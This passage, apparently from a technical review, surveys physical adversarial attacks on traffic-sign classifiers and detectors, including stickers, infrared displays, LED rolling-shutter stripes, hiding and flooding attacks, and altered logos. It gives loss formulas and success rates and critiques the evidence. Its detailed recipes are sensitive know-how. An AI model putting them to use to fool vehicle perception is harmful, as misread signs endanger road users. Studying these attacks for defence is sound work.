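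Making a perturbation more robust also makes it more visible. In the linear example, an attacker can guard against a slightly misaligned crop by changing whole 4-by-4 blocks instead of single pixels. A one-pixel error then removes a quarter of the effect instead of nearly all of it. But each block covers sixteen weights that partly cancel out, so most of the change has no effect. To flip the label, each pixel must change by about 1.0, the full range from black to white, compared with just under 0.2 before. Real classifiers are less extreme, but this helps explain why perturbations designed for the road tend to be bold patches rather than faint noise.

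The method also protects the perturbation only against the conditions the attacker included. Random changes in brightness simulate a cloudy afternoon better than they simulate rain on a windscreen.

### Robust Physical Perturbations, term by term

Eykholt and colleagues called their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It adds three things to the basic attack, one for each of the obstacles that a plain average over simulated views leaves open. In the notation used so far, it looks for the δ that minimises

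λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i [ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t) ]

The mask M is a grid the size of the classifier's input, with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the image and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the perturbation δ by M removes every change outside the permitted area, including any to the background. The attacker can also choose the shape of that area. The researchers made theirs resemble graffiti, which drivers often see on signs and ignore.

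The position of the mask affected how well the attack worked. To find a good position, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty favours a few large changes over many small ones, so the result showed which regions influenced the classifier most. They then placed the mask over those regions and ran the search again with a different penalty. The penalty is the first term of the formula, λ‖M·δ‖, and a larger λ gives a subtler perturbation.

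NPS stands for non-printability score, which the researchers took from earlier work on fooling face recognition with printed spectacle frames. For each colour in the perturbation, the program multiplies together the colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up these products. If a printer has only three greys, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a perturbation that uses only 0.5 scores zero because one of the distances is zero. One that uses only 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015. Minimising the total pulls each colour towards one that the printer can make.

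The last term is the average loss from EOT, except that the images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as versions altered with random crops and brightness changes. Tᵢ fits the perturbation to each image, so if the sign in a photograph is rotated, the perturbation rotates with it. Eykholt and colleagues contrasted this with work by Athalye and Sutskever from the same year, which simulated all its variation. They argued that a simulation can miss physical effects that a photograph captures.

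### The stop-sign tests of 2017

The researchers trained two classifiers and attacked them with white-box access. LISA-CNN was the small network for American signs described earlier. GTSRB-CNN was a larger network trained on the German benchmark, with an accuracy of 95.7%. The researchers had no German stop sign to photograph, so they replaced the stop signs in the German data with American ones.

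The lab test used photographs of a sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label and had labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. The drive-by test used video filmed from a car that started about 250 feet from the sign and approached it at up to 20 mph. It used every tenth frame, cropped to the sign.

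The best-known result comes from putting black and white stickers in the style of abstract art on a real stop sign. LISA-CNN labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in 100% of the lab photographs and 84.8% of the sampled video frames. GTSRB-CNN labelled a similarly altered sign "speed limit 80" in 80% of the lab photographs and 87.5% of the frames. A poster with subtler changes, covering the whole stop sign, succeeded against LISA-CNN in 100% of both the photographs and the frames. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering succeeded in only 66.67% of the lab photographs.

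These percentages come from few photographs. The 100% for the art stickers means 15 out of 15, and the classifier's average confidence in "speed limit 45" across them was only about 62%. The narrowest margin was at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where "speed limit 45" scored 37% and "stop" scored 31%. A system with a confidence threshold might have discarded some of these crops and reported no sign. The graffiti stickers failed in five photographs, four of them taken from 5 feet, so the classifier might have labeled that sign correctly just before the car passed it.

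The drive-by result matters more for a car, because if the system takes a majority vote over several frames, the attack can succeed even when some frames are classified correctly. The researchers sampled every tenth frame with such voting in mind, and sampling every fifteenth made no significant difference. If the correctly classified frames are spread evenly, a sign that fools the classifier in 84.8% of frames will be misclassified in nearly every vote.

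The researchers also cropped every image by hand to match the clean sign images they had used to design the stickers. When they repeated the art-sticker test with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the targeted success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, so looser cropping reduced the attacker's control over the label more than it helped the classifiers read the sign.

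### Patches around the edge of a sign

Passers-by can easily notice a sticker across the middle of a sign. Ji and colleagues moved the perturbation to a thin ring that follows the sign's outline and leaves its number or symbol clear. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. The attack works because classifiers use outlines and edges as well as the central symbol, so a change at the rim can still shift the classifier's scores.

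The researchers trained a second neural network to generate a ring for any sign image, instead of searching for each pattern separately. Its training loss combined EOT with penalties for colours and textures that didn't match the sign. The attack was untargeted and lowered the logit of the correct label. It needed the classifier's gradient, and therefore white-box access.

On image files, the rings' highest success rates against the four classifiers they were designed for ranged from 80% to 92%. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and cropped the photographs. The classifier whose weights they had used to design the rings misclassified 78.3% of the signs. Three others, whose weights they had not used, misclassified 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. These last three rates probably overstate how well the attack transfers, because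 the researchers printed the examples that had transferred best as image files.

The test also differed greatly from road conditions. A print 21 centimetres wide, the widest that fits on an upright A4 sheet, looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 76-centimetre stop sign does from about 5.4 metres. The phone's photos, at 3,072 by 3,072 pixels, also showed the print in much more detail than a driving camera shows a distant sign. Even so, the success rate fell as the distance grew.

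The claim that people would overlook the ring rests on image-similarity scores, and the researchers did not test it on people. Their penalty applied only when the average colour difference from the background exceeded 12, but the scale they cite describes differences of 10 or more as clearly noticeable.

### Infrared light from a spinning display

Some attacks use light that people can't see instead of altering the sign's surface. The image sensors in most cameras respond to near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Unless a filter blocks it, this light appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. An earlier attack on sign recognition reflected an infrared laser off the sign to produce purple or magenta spots in the image.

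In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) combined infrared light with persistence of vision, which makes a fast-spinning row of lights look like a solid disc. They mounted a small spinning display in front of a sign. With infrared lights, a person sees the sign through a nearly transparent blur, while the camera records a bright shape over part of it. The attacker can switch the lights on for one car and off for the next.

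A camera records the full shape only if its exposure, the time it spends collecting light for a frame, lasts at least one rotation of the display. In bright daylight, an exposure might last a thousandth of a second, so the display would have to spin at least 1,000 times per second. The attack is therefore limited to dim conditions such as dusk, night or an indoor car park.

The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights but does need to query a model. The researchers pasted pictures of the display onto an image of the sign at many positions, applied random changes in size, brightness and perspective, and counted how often the model gave a wrong label at each position. This is the same idea as EOT, with trial and error in place of the gradient. They ran this search on two classifiers, then tested the resulting positions on those two, eight other classifiers and two detectors, YOLO11 and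 Faster R-CNN.

The physical tests used a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, with a fixed camera 5 to 20 metres away. Any wrong label counted as a success. With a 30-centimetre display in front of the stop sign, one of the two classifiers used to choose the position was wrong in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. The other was wrong in 41% to 100% of frames. Most of the other ten models still labelled the stop sign correctly at 5 metres but failed completely at 20. Faster R-CNN was correct in every frame in seven of its eight tests and wrong in every frame in the eighth.

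A figure of 100% here means that a model misclassified nearly identical frames throughout a 30-second clip, so it is weaker evidence than the same figure from many viewpoints. When the display was spinning but unlit, the two main classifiers made almost no mistakes, so the light caused the errors, not the hardware. The display's position mattered up to 10 metres, where a badly placed display caused these classifiers to misclassify at most about 5% of frames. At 20 metres, the same position caused errors in 24% to 100% of frames, probably because glare covered more of the sign's small image.

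The attacker also had little control over which wrong label the classifier gave. The most common was "no vehicles", a German sign with a red ring around an empty white disc. A bright circle in the middle of a sign may look like that empty centre.

The researchers then tested a 15-centimetre display by driving towards the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park, starting 30 metres away and staying below 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames. ResNet-50, which the researchers had used to choose positions for the smaller displays, was among the least affected, at 28% to 64%. A car takes about 11 seconds to cover 30 metres at 10 km/h, compared with about 2 seconds at 50 km/h, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. The camera had no infrared filter, and the attack stopped working when they fitted one. They tested the models individually, without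 a detector passing crops to a classifier, and did not test how a vehicle would respond.

### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

The other light-based attack exploits the rolling shutter that most camera sensors use. The sensor starts exposing the top row first and each following row slightly later. If a light flickers during this process, some rows receive more of it than others, and the image shows horizontal stripes. People can't see flicker faster than about 50 to 90 times per second, so a lamp that flickers faster than that looks steady to them.

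Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used this effect to build an attack called GhostStripe, in which coloured LEDs near a sign shine on its surface. They gave a fuller account in a journal version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (2025). For each colour, they modelled the brightness of a pixel in column u and row v as

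I(u, v) = I_amb(u, v) + I_att(u, v) · g(v)

I_amb is the image in ordinary light, and I_att is the image the LEDs alone would produce at full power. The factor g(v), which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average LED intensity while row v is exposed. It depends only on the row, so the attacker can draw stripes but not arbitrary patterns.

Suppose each row starts 30 microseconds after the one above, and the LEDs come on for 3 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the flash reaches about 130 rows, half of them at full strength. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, it reaches about 430 rows, but none gets more than 30% of the full effect. Long exposures therefore blur the stripes into a faint glow. The stripes stay sharp in short exposures, but cameras use those in strong light, when the LEDs add relatively little to the scene.

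The formula is differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access can use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the LED signal. Guo and colleagues also tested what they call black-box access, in which the attacker has a working copy of the classifier and sees its labels and scores but not its weights, which is still more than a driver could learn from a dashboard. In both cases, the attacker needs to know the camera's main specifications.

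The attack has to produce the same wrong label from frame to frame, because a label that keeps changing could alert the car's software to a fault. The stripes drift up or down the image unless the light pattern repeats at exactly the camera's frame rate. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so the attacker has to track the car and adjust the light to keep the same stripes on the sign.

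Even then, the attacker doesn't know when each frame begins, so the stripes land at an unknown height on the sign. The researchers therefore minimised the average loss over all possible heights, as EOT does over angles and distances. This version is untargeted. The targeted version requires physical access to the victim's car, because it uses a sensor attached to the camera wiring to detect the start of each frame. An attacker with that access could tamper with the car in simpler ways.

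The researchers tested both versions on a real road with a moving car, at distances of 10 to 32 metres. They used the camera model specified in the reference hardware for Baidu's Apollo. Its images went to a YOLO detector, which passed crops to a separate classifier trained on the German benchmark. Without the attack, the classifier labelled every test frame correctly. At best, the untargeted attack succeeded in 94% of frames and the targeted one in 97%.

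The stripes changed the label but left the detector working normally. Its boxes with and without the attack had an average IoU of about 0.94, and when the researchers used the boxes from the attack to crop clean images, the classifier labelled every crop correctly. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used the same effect on traffic lights, with a laser putting a coloured stripe over the light in the image to confuse the recognition of its colour. That attack required aiming the laser into the camera lens, whereas GhostStripe only requires lighting the sign.

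### Comparing the four attacks

| Attack | Access assumed | Physical test | Success rate | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, Eykholt and colleagues | Weights | Real stop sign, 5 to 40 feet in the lab, then a drive-by from 250 feet | Chosen label: 100% in the lab and 84.8% of frames (LISA-CNN), 80% and 87.5% (GTSRB-CNN) | Classifier only, on hand-made crops |
| Edge patches, Ji and colleagues | Weights of one classifier | A4 prints at 0.5 to 1.5 metres | Any wrong label: 78.3%, or 43.3% to 51.7% on other classifiers | Classifiers only, on cropped photographs |
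| Infrared display, Kühr and colleagues | Queries to a model, and a camera without an infrared filter | Two real signs at 5 to 20 metres, then a slow drive indoors | Any wrong label: 0% to 100% by model and distance, 23% to 98% of frames in the drive | Ten classifiers and two detectors, each on its own |
| Rolling-shutter stripes, Guo and colleagues | Camera details and a copy of the classifier, plus access to the car for a chosen label | Real road and moving car, 10 to 32 metres | Up to 94% for any wrong label, up to 97% for a chosen one | Detector and separate classifier together |

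The attacks can't be ranked by their success rates, because forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error at all, and the tests differed in distance, camera and what counted as a trial. The rolling-shutter test is the most relevant to a pipeline with a separate classifier, because a detector selected the crops while the car was moving. However, that attack also needs the most roadside equipment. The stickers need no power or tracking once in place, but Eykholt and colleagues tested them on crops prepared by hand.

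Weather is the largest gap in this evidence. Eykholt and colleagues named weather as an obstacle but reported no tests in rain, fog or snow. Ji and colleagues photographed their prints in daylight, and Kühr and colleagues varied the light but not the weather.

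## Whether an attack on the classifier survives the detector

In the 2017 stop-sign tests, the researchers cropped the sign by hand from every photograph and video frame before the classifier labelled it. A driving system has to detect the sign first, and during 2017 and 2018 researchers disagreed over whether altered signs would still cause errors in such a system.

### The case that detectors resist altered signs

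The dispute began shortly before the stickers appeared. Lu, Sibai and colleagues attacked YOLO in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), using the sign method, its iterated form and a third method that searches for smaller changes. They printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered with the iterated method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

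They concluded that an altered sign might fool a car at one distance but not throughout its approach, and that a majority vote over recent frames would correct the error. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running on two frames per second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered prints. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

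These tests used weak attacks. The researchers computed each perturbation for a single photograph, without averaging over views. Their loss also pushed all of YOLO's output numbers towards zero, including the box coordinates, and they admitted that this wasted effort on irrelevant targets. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, which left few detections for an attack to suppress.

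One result, however, suggests that a perturbation aimed at a classifier can also weaken a detector. The researchers computed perturbations on a separately trained traffic-sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. With the sign method, YOLO's detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. This attack grew stronger with distance, probably because its patterns were coarser. There were only 30 prints, so the rates of 30% and 7% represent nine prints and two.

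By October, the altered stop signs were well known. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and his colleagues ran unmodified YOLO and Faster R-CNN on them. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers gave four reasons why a sign that fools a classifier might not fool a detector.

**Cropping.** Accurate cropping by hand removes much of the variation in scale and slant that a moving camera produces, which is a fair criticism of the test. However, a pipeline with a separate classifier also removes differences in scale, because it resizes every crop to fixed dimensions. Resizing doesn't straighten a sign seen from the side, but the best stickers had worked in lab photographs taken up to 60 degrees off-centre.

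**Input size.** Lu and his co-authors argued that an input of 32 by 32 pixels is easy to change. This is the weakest reason. In the linear example, the attacker's advantage grows with the number of pixels, so a larger input needs a smaller change to each pixel. A detector's larger input also doesn't necessarily show the sign in more detail. At the input size of the first YOLO, the 40-pixel stop sign in the earlier example would be only 14 pixels wide and 25 high.

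A detector has to find its own box and places it imprecisely, so the stickers fall in a slightly different part of each crop. This can ruin a finely tuned perturbation, as in the linear example, but the bold stickers still caused an error on at least 90% of the partly random crops.

Detectors use the surroundings as well as the sign. In the July experiments, YOLO found the stop sign in 30% of the full photographs but in only 11% after the researchers cropped them to the sign. Part of that drop may come from the unusual framing, because objects in YOLO's training photographs seldom fill the picture. Using the surroundings can protect a single network from an attack, but it does little to protect a separate classifier.

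In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry argued in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that an attack on a sign classifier poses no particular threat, because such a classifier has little use except as a component of a sign detector. That is true for anyone using YOLO or Faster R-CNN as supplied, since neither has a separate classifier to attack. But a classifier is such a component in every pipeline that runs it separately, including Edge-TSR and Apollo's traffic-light software. In these pipelines, the detector only has to find the altered sign and pass it on, and the October test suggests that ordinary detectors would do so. The October result, which counts against the attack on a single network, therefore helps an attacker who targets a separate classifier.

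### Hiding a sign from every box

The same December paper described an attack that worked on a detector. Lu and colleagues took frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs and searched for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign scores in all of them. Of three printed patterns, only the most extreme worked well on a real sign. Against a background of trees, Faster R-CNN detected a bright print of it in 1 of 35 frames and an ordinary, smaller sign in 29 of 35. It detected a darker print of the same pattern in 12 of 42 frames, so even this attack depended heavily on brightness.

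Every pattern that worked needed large changes, and patches confined to part of the sign succeeded only occasionally. The researchers suggested that predicting a box is a natural defence. That same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), from the team behind the original stickers, reported the opposite. It described stickers that fooled YOLO but did not yet disclose the algorithm used to make them.

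They published it the following year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted Robust Physical Perturbations to YOLO v2, which divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each. That makes 1,805 boxes, any of which could report the stop sign. Their disappearance attack therefore minimises the highest stop-sign probability in the whole image:

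J = max over s, b of P(s, b, "stop")

Here s is a cell, b is one of its boxes and P is the probability that the box holds a stop sign. If three boxes give the sign probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the attack lowers the 0.8 until it falls below 0.6, then keeps lowering whichever probability is highest. The detector stops reporting the sign when every box's probability is below the detection threshold, which is 0.25 by default.

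The researchers also had the program place and rotate the sign at random during the search, because early versions failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. They replaced the penalty on the size of the changes with one on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty favours smooth patches, which a camera can still resolve from further away. In a row of ten pixels, for example, changes that alternate between +0.2 and −0.2 score 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, while five changes of +0.2 followed by five of −0.2 score only 0.4.

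The researchers tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom. They started filming 30 feet away and continued until the sign was out of view. They used YOLO's weights to design both attacks, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attacks transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

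| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues answered the argument about majority votes by pointing out that YOLO missed the sign in most frames. This was true in all four YOLO tests, but Faster R-CNN still found the sign in most outdoor frames. The stickers also often failed once part of the sign had left the picture. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) later found, similarly, that tracking across frames made attacks harder but did not stop carefully designed ones.

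The test probably overstates the attack's success for two reasons. The study gives no detection rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so some of the missed frames may be ordinary errors. The version of Faster R-CNN also reported only objects that scored at least 80%, which makes it easier to hide a sign. The range was also short. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 30 feet in about 0.7 seconds, and a driver or control system would need to know about the stop sign well before the car is that close.

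The same researchers tried an appearing attack, which first raises a box's confidence above 0.2 and then raises the probability that the box holds a stop sign. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) developed both hiding and appearing attacks further and tested them on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

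### ShapeShifter and the wrong label

Hiding a sign does not show that an attacker can choose what a detector reports instead. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attempted this with Faster R-CNN. Several region proposals usually cover the same sign, and if the class head labels even one of them "stop sign", the detector may still report it. The attack therefore minimises the average label error over all *m* proposals:

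E_T [ (1/m) Σᵢ J(rᵢ, t) ] + c‖x′ − x‖²

Here rᵢ is a proposal, t is the label the attacker wants, x is the original sign and x′ is the altered one. E_T averages over random backgrounds, positions, angles and sizes, as in expectation over transformation. The last term keeps the altered sign close to the original, and a smaller c allows larger changes.

Faster R-CNN discards many proposed boxes before labelling them, and this step has no useful gradient. So at each step of the attack, Chen and colleagues ran the proposal stage normally, then treated the surviving boxes as fixed while they computed the gradient for the labels. The attack therefore mainly targets the class head, the part of Faster R-CNN that most resembles a separate classifier, rather than the search for boxes.

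The researchers altered only the red part of the sign, so the word "STOP" remained legible. They printed one sign designed to make the detector see a person, another to make it see a sports ball, and a third to produce any error. They photographed each from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The detector gave "person" as its top label in 13 photographs of the first sign and "sports ball" in six of the second. For each of these two signs, it did not give the label "stop sign" in 14 of the 15 photographs. Subtler versions of the two signs produced the chosen label in only two and four photographs, respectively.

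A drive-by test in a car park gave a more mixed result. The car started about 200 feet from the altered stop sign, which had an ordinary one beside it, and approached at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame.

| Altered sign | Frames | Chosen label | Stop sign | Other label | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 1 | 0 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 0 | 284 |
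| Any error | 367 | Not applicable | 0 | 6 | 361 |

In one of the frames counted under "sports ball", the detector also reported an apple. The detector almost never reported a stop sign for any of the three signs, but the two targeted ones hid the sign more often than they produced the chosen label. On the road, an attack optimised for misclassification can therefore mainly hide the sign instead.

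The signs transferred unevenly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested the 15 indoor photographs of each sign on seven of them and counted a transfer as a failure if the detector found any stop sign with at least 30% confidence. The third sign failed in all 15 photographs on six of the seven detectors. The "person" sign failed in only one photograph on one version of Faster R-CNN but in all 15 on another. The two versions use different networks to extract features, so knowing only that a car uses Faster R-CNN would not tell an attacker whether the sign would work.

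Eykholt and colleagues reported much better transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN indoors, but their test was easier for an attack to pass. They counted a stop sign as hidden if it was detected with less than 80% confidence, whereas the ShapeShifter test used a threshold of 30%.

By the end of 2018, printed patterns had fooled detectors, which disproved the claim that none could. Lu and colleagues had still been right about the original stickers, and fooling a detector had required a new loss function and more variation in the search.

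*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objected to this line of research because an attacker needs less expertise to put a bag over a stop sign, knock it down or cover it with a picture of another sign. A self-driving car also has to cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up. This is a good argument against treating a missed stop sign as a danger unique to adversarial attacks. It is weaker when the attacker wants people to see a normal sign while the car reads something else, although the bold patterns in these studies only partly achieve that.

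### Attacks on boxes, labels and duplicates

A detector makes several decisions before it reports an object, and the attacker's choice of target determines what reaches a separate classifier.

An attack on the labels leaves most of the boxes in place. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation, which assigns a random wrong label to every proposal and changes the image until the network outputs those labels. This can make a detector with many classes report a stop sign as something else. A detector trained only to find "sign" has no other class to report, so the same attack can make it miss a sign or report a false one but can't change "stop" to "speed limit 45".

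An attack on the proposals interferes with the search for objects. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) combined two losses in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*. One lowers the confidence of every proposal that overlaps a real object, so that the network treats the object as background. The other pushes the predicted corrections to the box edges towards very large values, so that any surviving box no longer fits. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes a similar loss, which leaves fewer proposals and distorts the remaining boxes.

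On 3,000 COCO images, the attack by Li and colleagues cut the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 59.2% to 5.1%, while random noise cut it only to 58.7%. They then combined perturbations computed on five proposal networks and tested them on R-FCN, which they had not used to design the attack. R-FCN's mAP fell from 60.1% to 47.0%. The attack altered whole image files, which someone at the roadside cannot do. It also needs a proposal stage to attack, and *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) points out that methods built on proposals don't carry over to one-stage detectors, which have no proposal stage.

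In a pipeline with a separate classifier, a sign that the detector misses never reaches the classifier. A distorted box can give the classifier a crop that contains half a sign or mostly background. The classifier may then return a wrong label, but the attacker has little control over which one, and a perturbation designed for a well-placed crop may stop working.

The last target is non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicates when a detector produces many overlapping boxes for one object, as it usually does. For each class, the program keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards any other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, then repeats this with the remaining boxes. With a threshold of 0.5, it would discard one of two 40-pixel boxes with centres 10 pixels apart, because their IoU is 0.6. If an attacker shrinks both boxes to 8 pixels without moving their centres, they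 no longer overlap, and the program keeps both.

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) used this weakness to flood YOLOv3 with false detections. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image. The attack raises the boxes' confidence and shrinks their area, so that they survive the confidence threshold and the removal of duplicates. At least 90% of the reported boxes were false at every attack strength, and the share reached up to 99.9% at high strength. The detector's mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to zero for all but the weakest versions of the attack. The attack also worked in an indoor test with printed posters.

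A separate classifier has to label another crop for each false box. At Edge-TSR's 20 milliseconds per crop, 100 false boxes would add two seconds of processing to a single frame. The classifier might also receive only a tiny fragment of the real sign.

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to cause delay. The perturbation adds phantom objects to overload the step that removes duplicate detections, but it keeps the real detections so that the attack can go unnoticed for longer. A car may then identify a sign correctly but too late to act on it.

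### Multiplying the two chances

To make a separate-classifier pipeline report the wrong sign, an attacker needs two things to happen in the same frame. The detector has to pass the altered sign to the classifier, and the classifier has to mislabel it:

P(wrong label) = P(detector passes the sign) × P(classifier errs, given that the detector passed it)

If the detector detects the altered sign in 90% of frames and the classifier mislabels 80% of the resulting crops, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of frames. If a bolder perturbation cuts detection to 40% and the classifier's error rate stays the same, the attack succeeds in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of frames.

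| Perturbation | Wrong label | No sign reported | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Bolder | 32% | 60% | 8% |

The bolder perturbation is worse for an attacker who wants a false speed limit, and its success could not exceed 40% however often the classifier erred. But it also works partly as a hiding attack, and the system now reads the sign correctly in only 8% of frames. Counting only wrong labels would make the system appear safer than before.

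The second probability has to come from the detector's own crops of the altered sign. Hand-made crops can give the wrong figure, because a detector places boxes less accurately than a person does and tends to miss certain views. If it misses mainly distant signs, for example, the classifier receives mostly close views, where its error rate may be quite different.

Existing evidence suggests that the detector often passes an attack on to the classifier. Standard detectors found the original stop signs about as well as ordinary ones, and the rolling-shutter stripes hardly moved the detector's boxes. But in the July 2017 tests, sign-method perturbations computed on a classifier cut YOLO's detection rate to 70% of its normal level at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres.

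If a system votes over several frames and ignores those in which the detector found nothing, poor detection can delay a false label without preventing it. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over the last five crops it has labelled, and the classifier mislabels each crop with a probability of 80%, always as the same wrong sign. If the errors are independent, the wrong label wins 94% of the votes. That figure is only illustrative, because errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. The detection rate affects only how long the system takes to collect five crops, which is about six frames at a rate of 90% and 12 or 13 at 40%.

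## What goes wrong where the detector hands over to the classifier

The attacks described so far mostly altered a real sign or the light falling on it. An attacker can also exploit the hand-over from detector to classifier. The detector sends the classifier objects that aren't signs, and the pipeline doesn't compare what the detector found with the label the classifier gives it. Systems that read traffic lights often use a stored map to choose which part of the image to search.

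### How a logo becomes a road sign

The detector that Sitawarin and colleagues used looks for circles, so it sends round company logos and blank discs to the classifier along with speed limit signs. Their classifier then gives every crop one of 43 German sign labels.

The classifier labelled 98.5% of the GTSRB validation images correctly. Every image in that set shows a sign on the list, so the figure doesn't measure how the classifier handles anything else. *DARTS* reports an mAP of 77.1% for finding and labelling signs in whole road scenes.

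The researchers expected ordinary logos to cause little trouble. They made 100 versions of each logo with random changes in angle, brightness and size. The label changed from version to version, and the average confidence was low. Real signs kept the correct label with a confidence close to 1. A system could therefore discard most logos by setting a high confidence threshold or ignoring objects whose label keeps changing.

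The attack makes a logo pass both tests. In the notation used earlier, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

c · (1/B) Σᵢ F(Tᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L)

where F = max(highest rival logit − target logit, −K).

The first term averages F over B random views, as in expectation over transformation, so that the label stays the same as the view changes. F falls as the target label's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once the target's logit is K higher, so a larger K gives higher confidence. The second term keeps the change small but doesn't reward shrinking it below L, because very faint changes would disappear in printing.

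An attacker who alters a stop sign has to overcome the strong evidence it already gives the classifier for "stop", whereas a logo usually gives no label much support. Altering a logo produces an appearing attack, and the attacker needs only one picture of the logo and doesn't have to touch a road sign. For a blank sign, the researchers dropped the penalty on the size of the change and used the mask M to confine it to a shape, such as a star or the words "Hello, World!".

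### Softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the labels on the list and leaves no share for "none of these". Suppose a round logo gets logits of 1.0 for "stop", 0.6 for "speed limit 45" and 0.2 for "yield". The probabilities are 47%, 32% and 21%, so a threshold of 90% rejects the crop. If the attacker raises only the "speed limit 45" logit, to 6.0, its probability becomes 99% and the crop passes. F, which here is the "stop" logit minus the "speed limit 45" logit, falls from 0.4 to −5.

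An unaltered object can also get a high score. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the top label the same 84.4% as the stop sign's 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier example. Even if the low values reflected a poor match with every sign on the list, the percentages would not show it. Confidence can also rise when an input has a stronger colour or pattern than anything in the training data. If that doubled the stop sign's logits to 8, 4 and 2, the top score would rise from 84.4% to 98%.

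*DARTS* found that the classifier labelled plain coloured discs with high confidence, but that the label changed with the disc's orientation and brightness. A high confidence threshold would therefore reject most unaltered logos but not plain discs. To reject the discs, a system would also have to check that the label stays the same from frame to frame.

### Results on image files and on the road

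In tests on image files, the researchers altered seven logos to make the classifier mistake them for traffic signs, with 20 target signs for each logo. The classifier gave the target label to 85.71% of the 140 altered images and to 65.07% of their randomly transformed copies. When the researchers altered 22 high-resolution pictures of real signs in the same way, the rates were lower, at 54.34% of the 440 altered images and 36.65% of the transformed copies. This fits the idea that an attack has less evidence to overcome in a logo than in a real sign.

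The road tests used two examples of each kind, printed as 30-inch posters and chosen from those that had worked well in simulation. A car with a camera behind the windscreen approached each poster from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h, and the pipeline processed every fifth frame. The table gives the share of detected signs that got the attacker's chosen label.

| Starting image | *Rogue Signs* | *DARTS* | *DARTS*, second classifier, best poster only |
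|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 95.74% | 92.82% | 96.68% |
| Logo | 56.60% | 52.50% | 32.73% |
| Blank sign | 95.24% | 96.51% | 97.71% |

The abstract of *Rogue Signs* claims success rates above 95% in both physical and digital tests, but the paper's logo attacks had much lower success rates on the road. Its best digital figure, 99.07%, comes from 1,000 altered pictures of real signs, not from logos. The road figures also leave out frames in which the detector found nothing, so they measure only how often the classifier errs on the crops it receives.

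The road test used only two posters of each kind, so it can't show that logos are harder to use than blank signs. *DARTS* suggests that the logo's target label happened to be difficult, while the real-sign attack only had to turn one speed limit into another.

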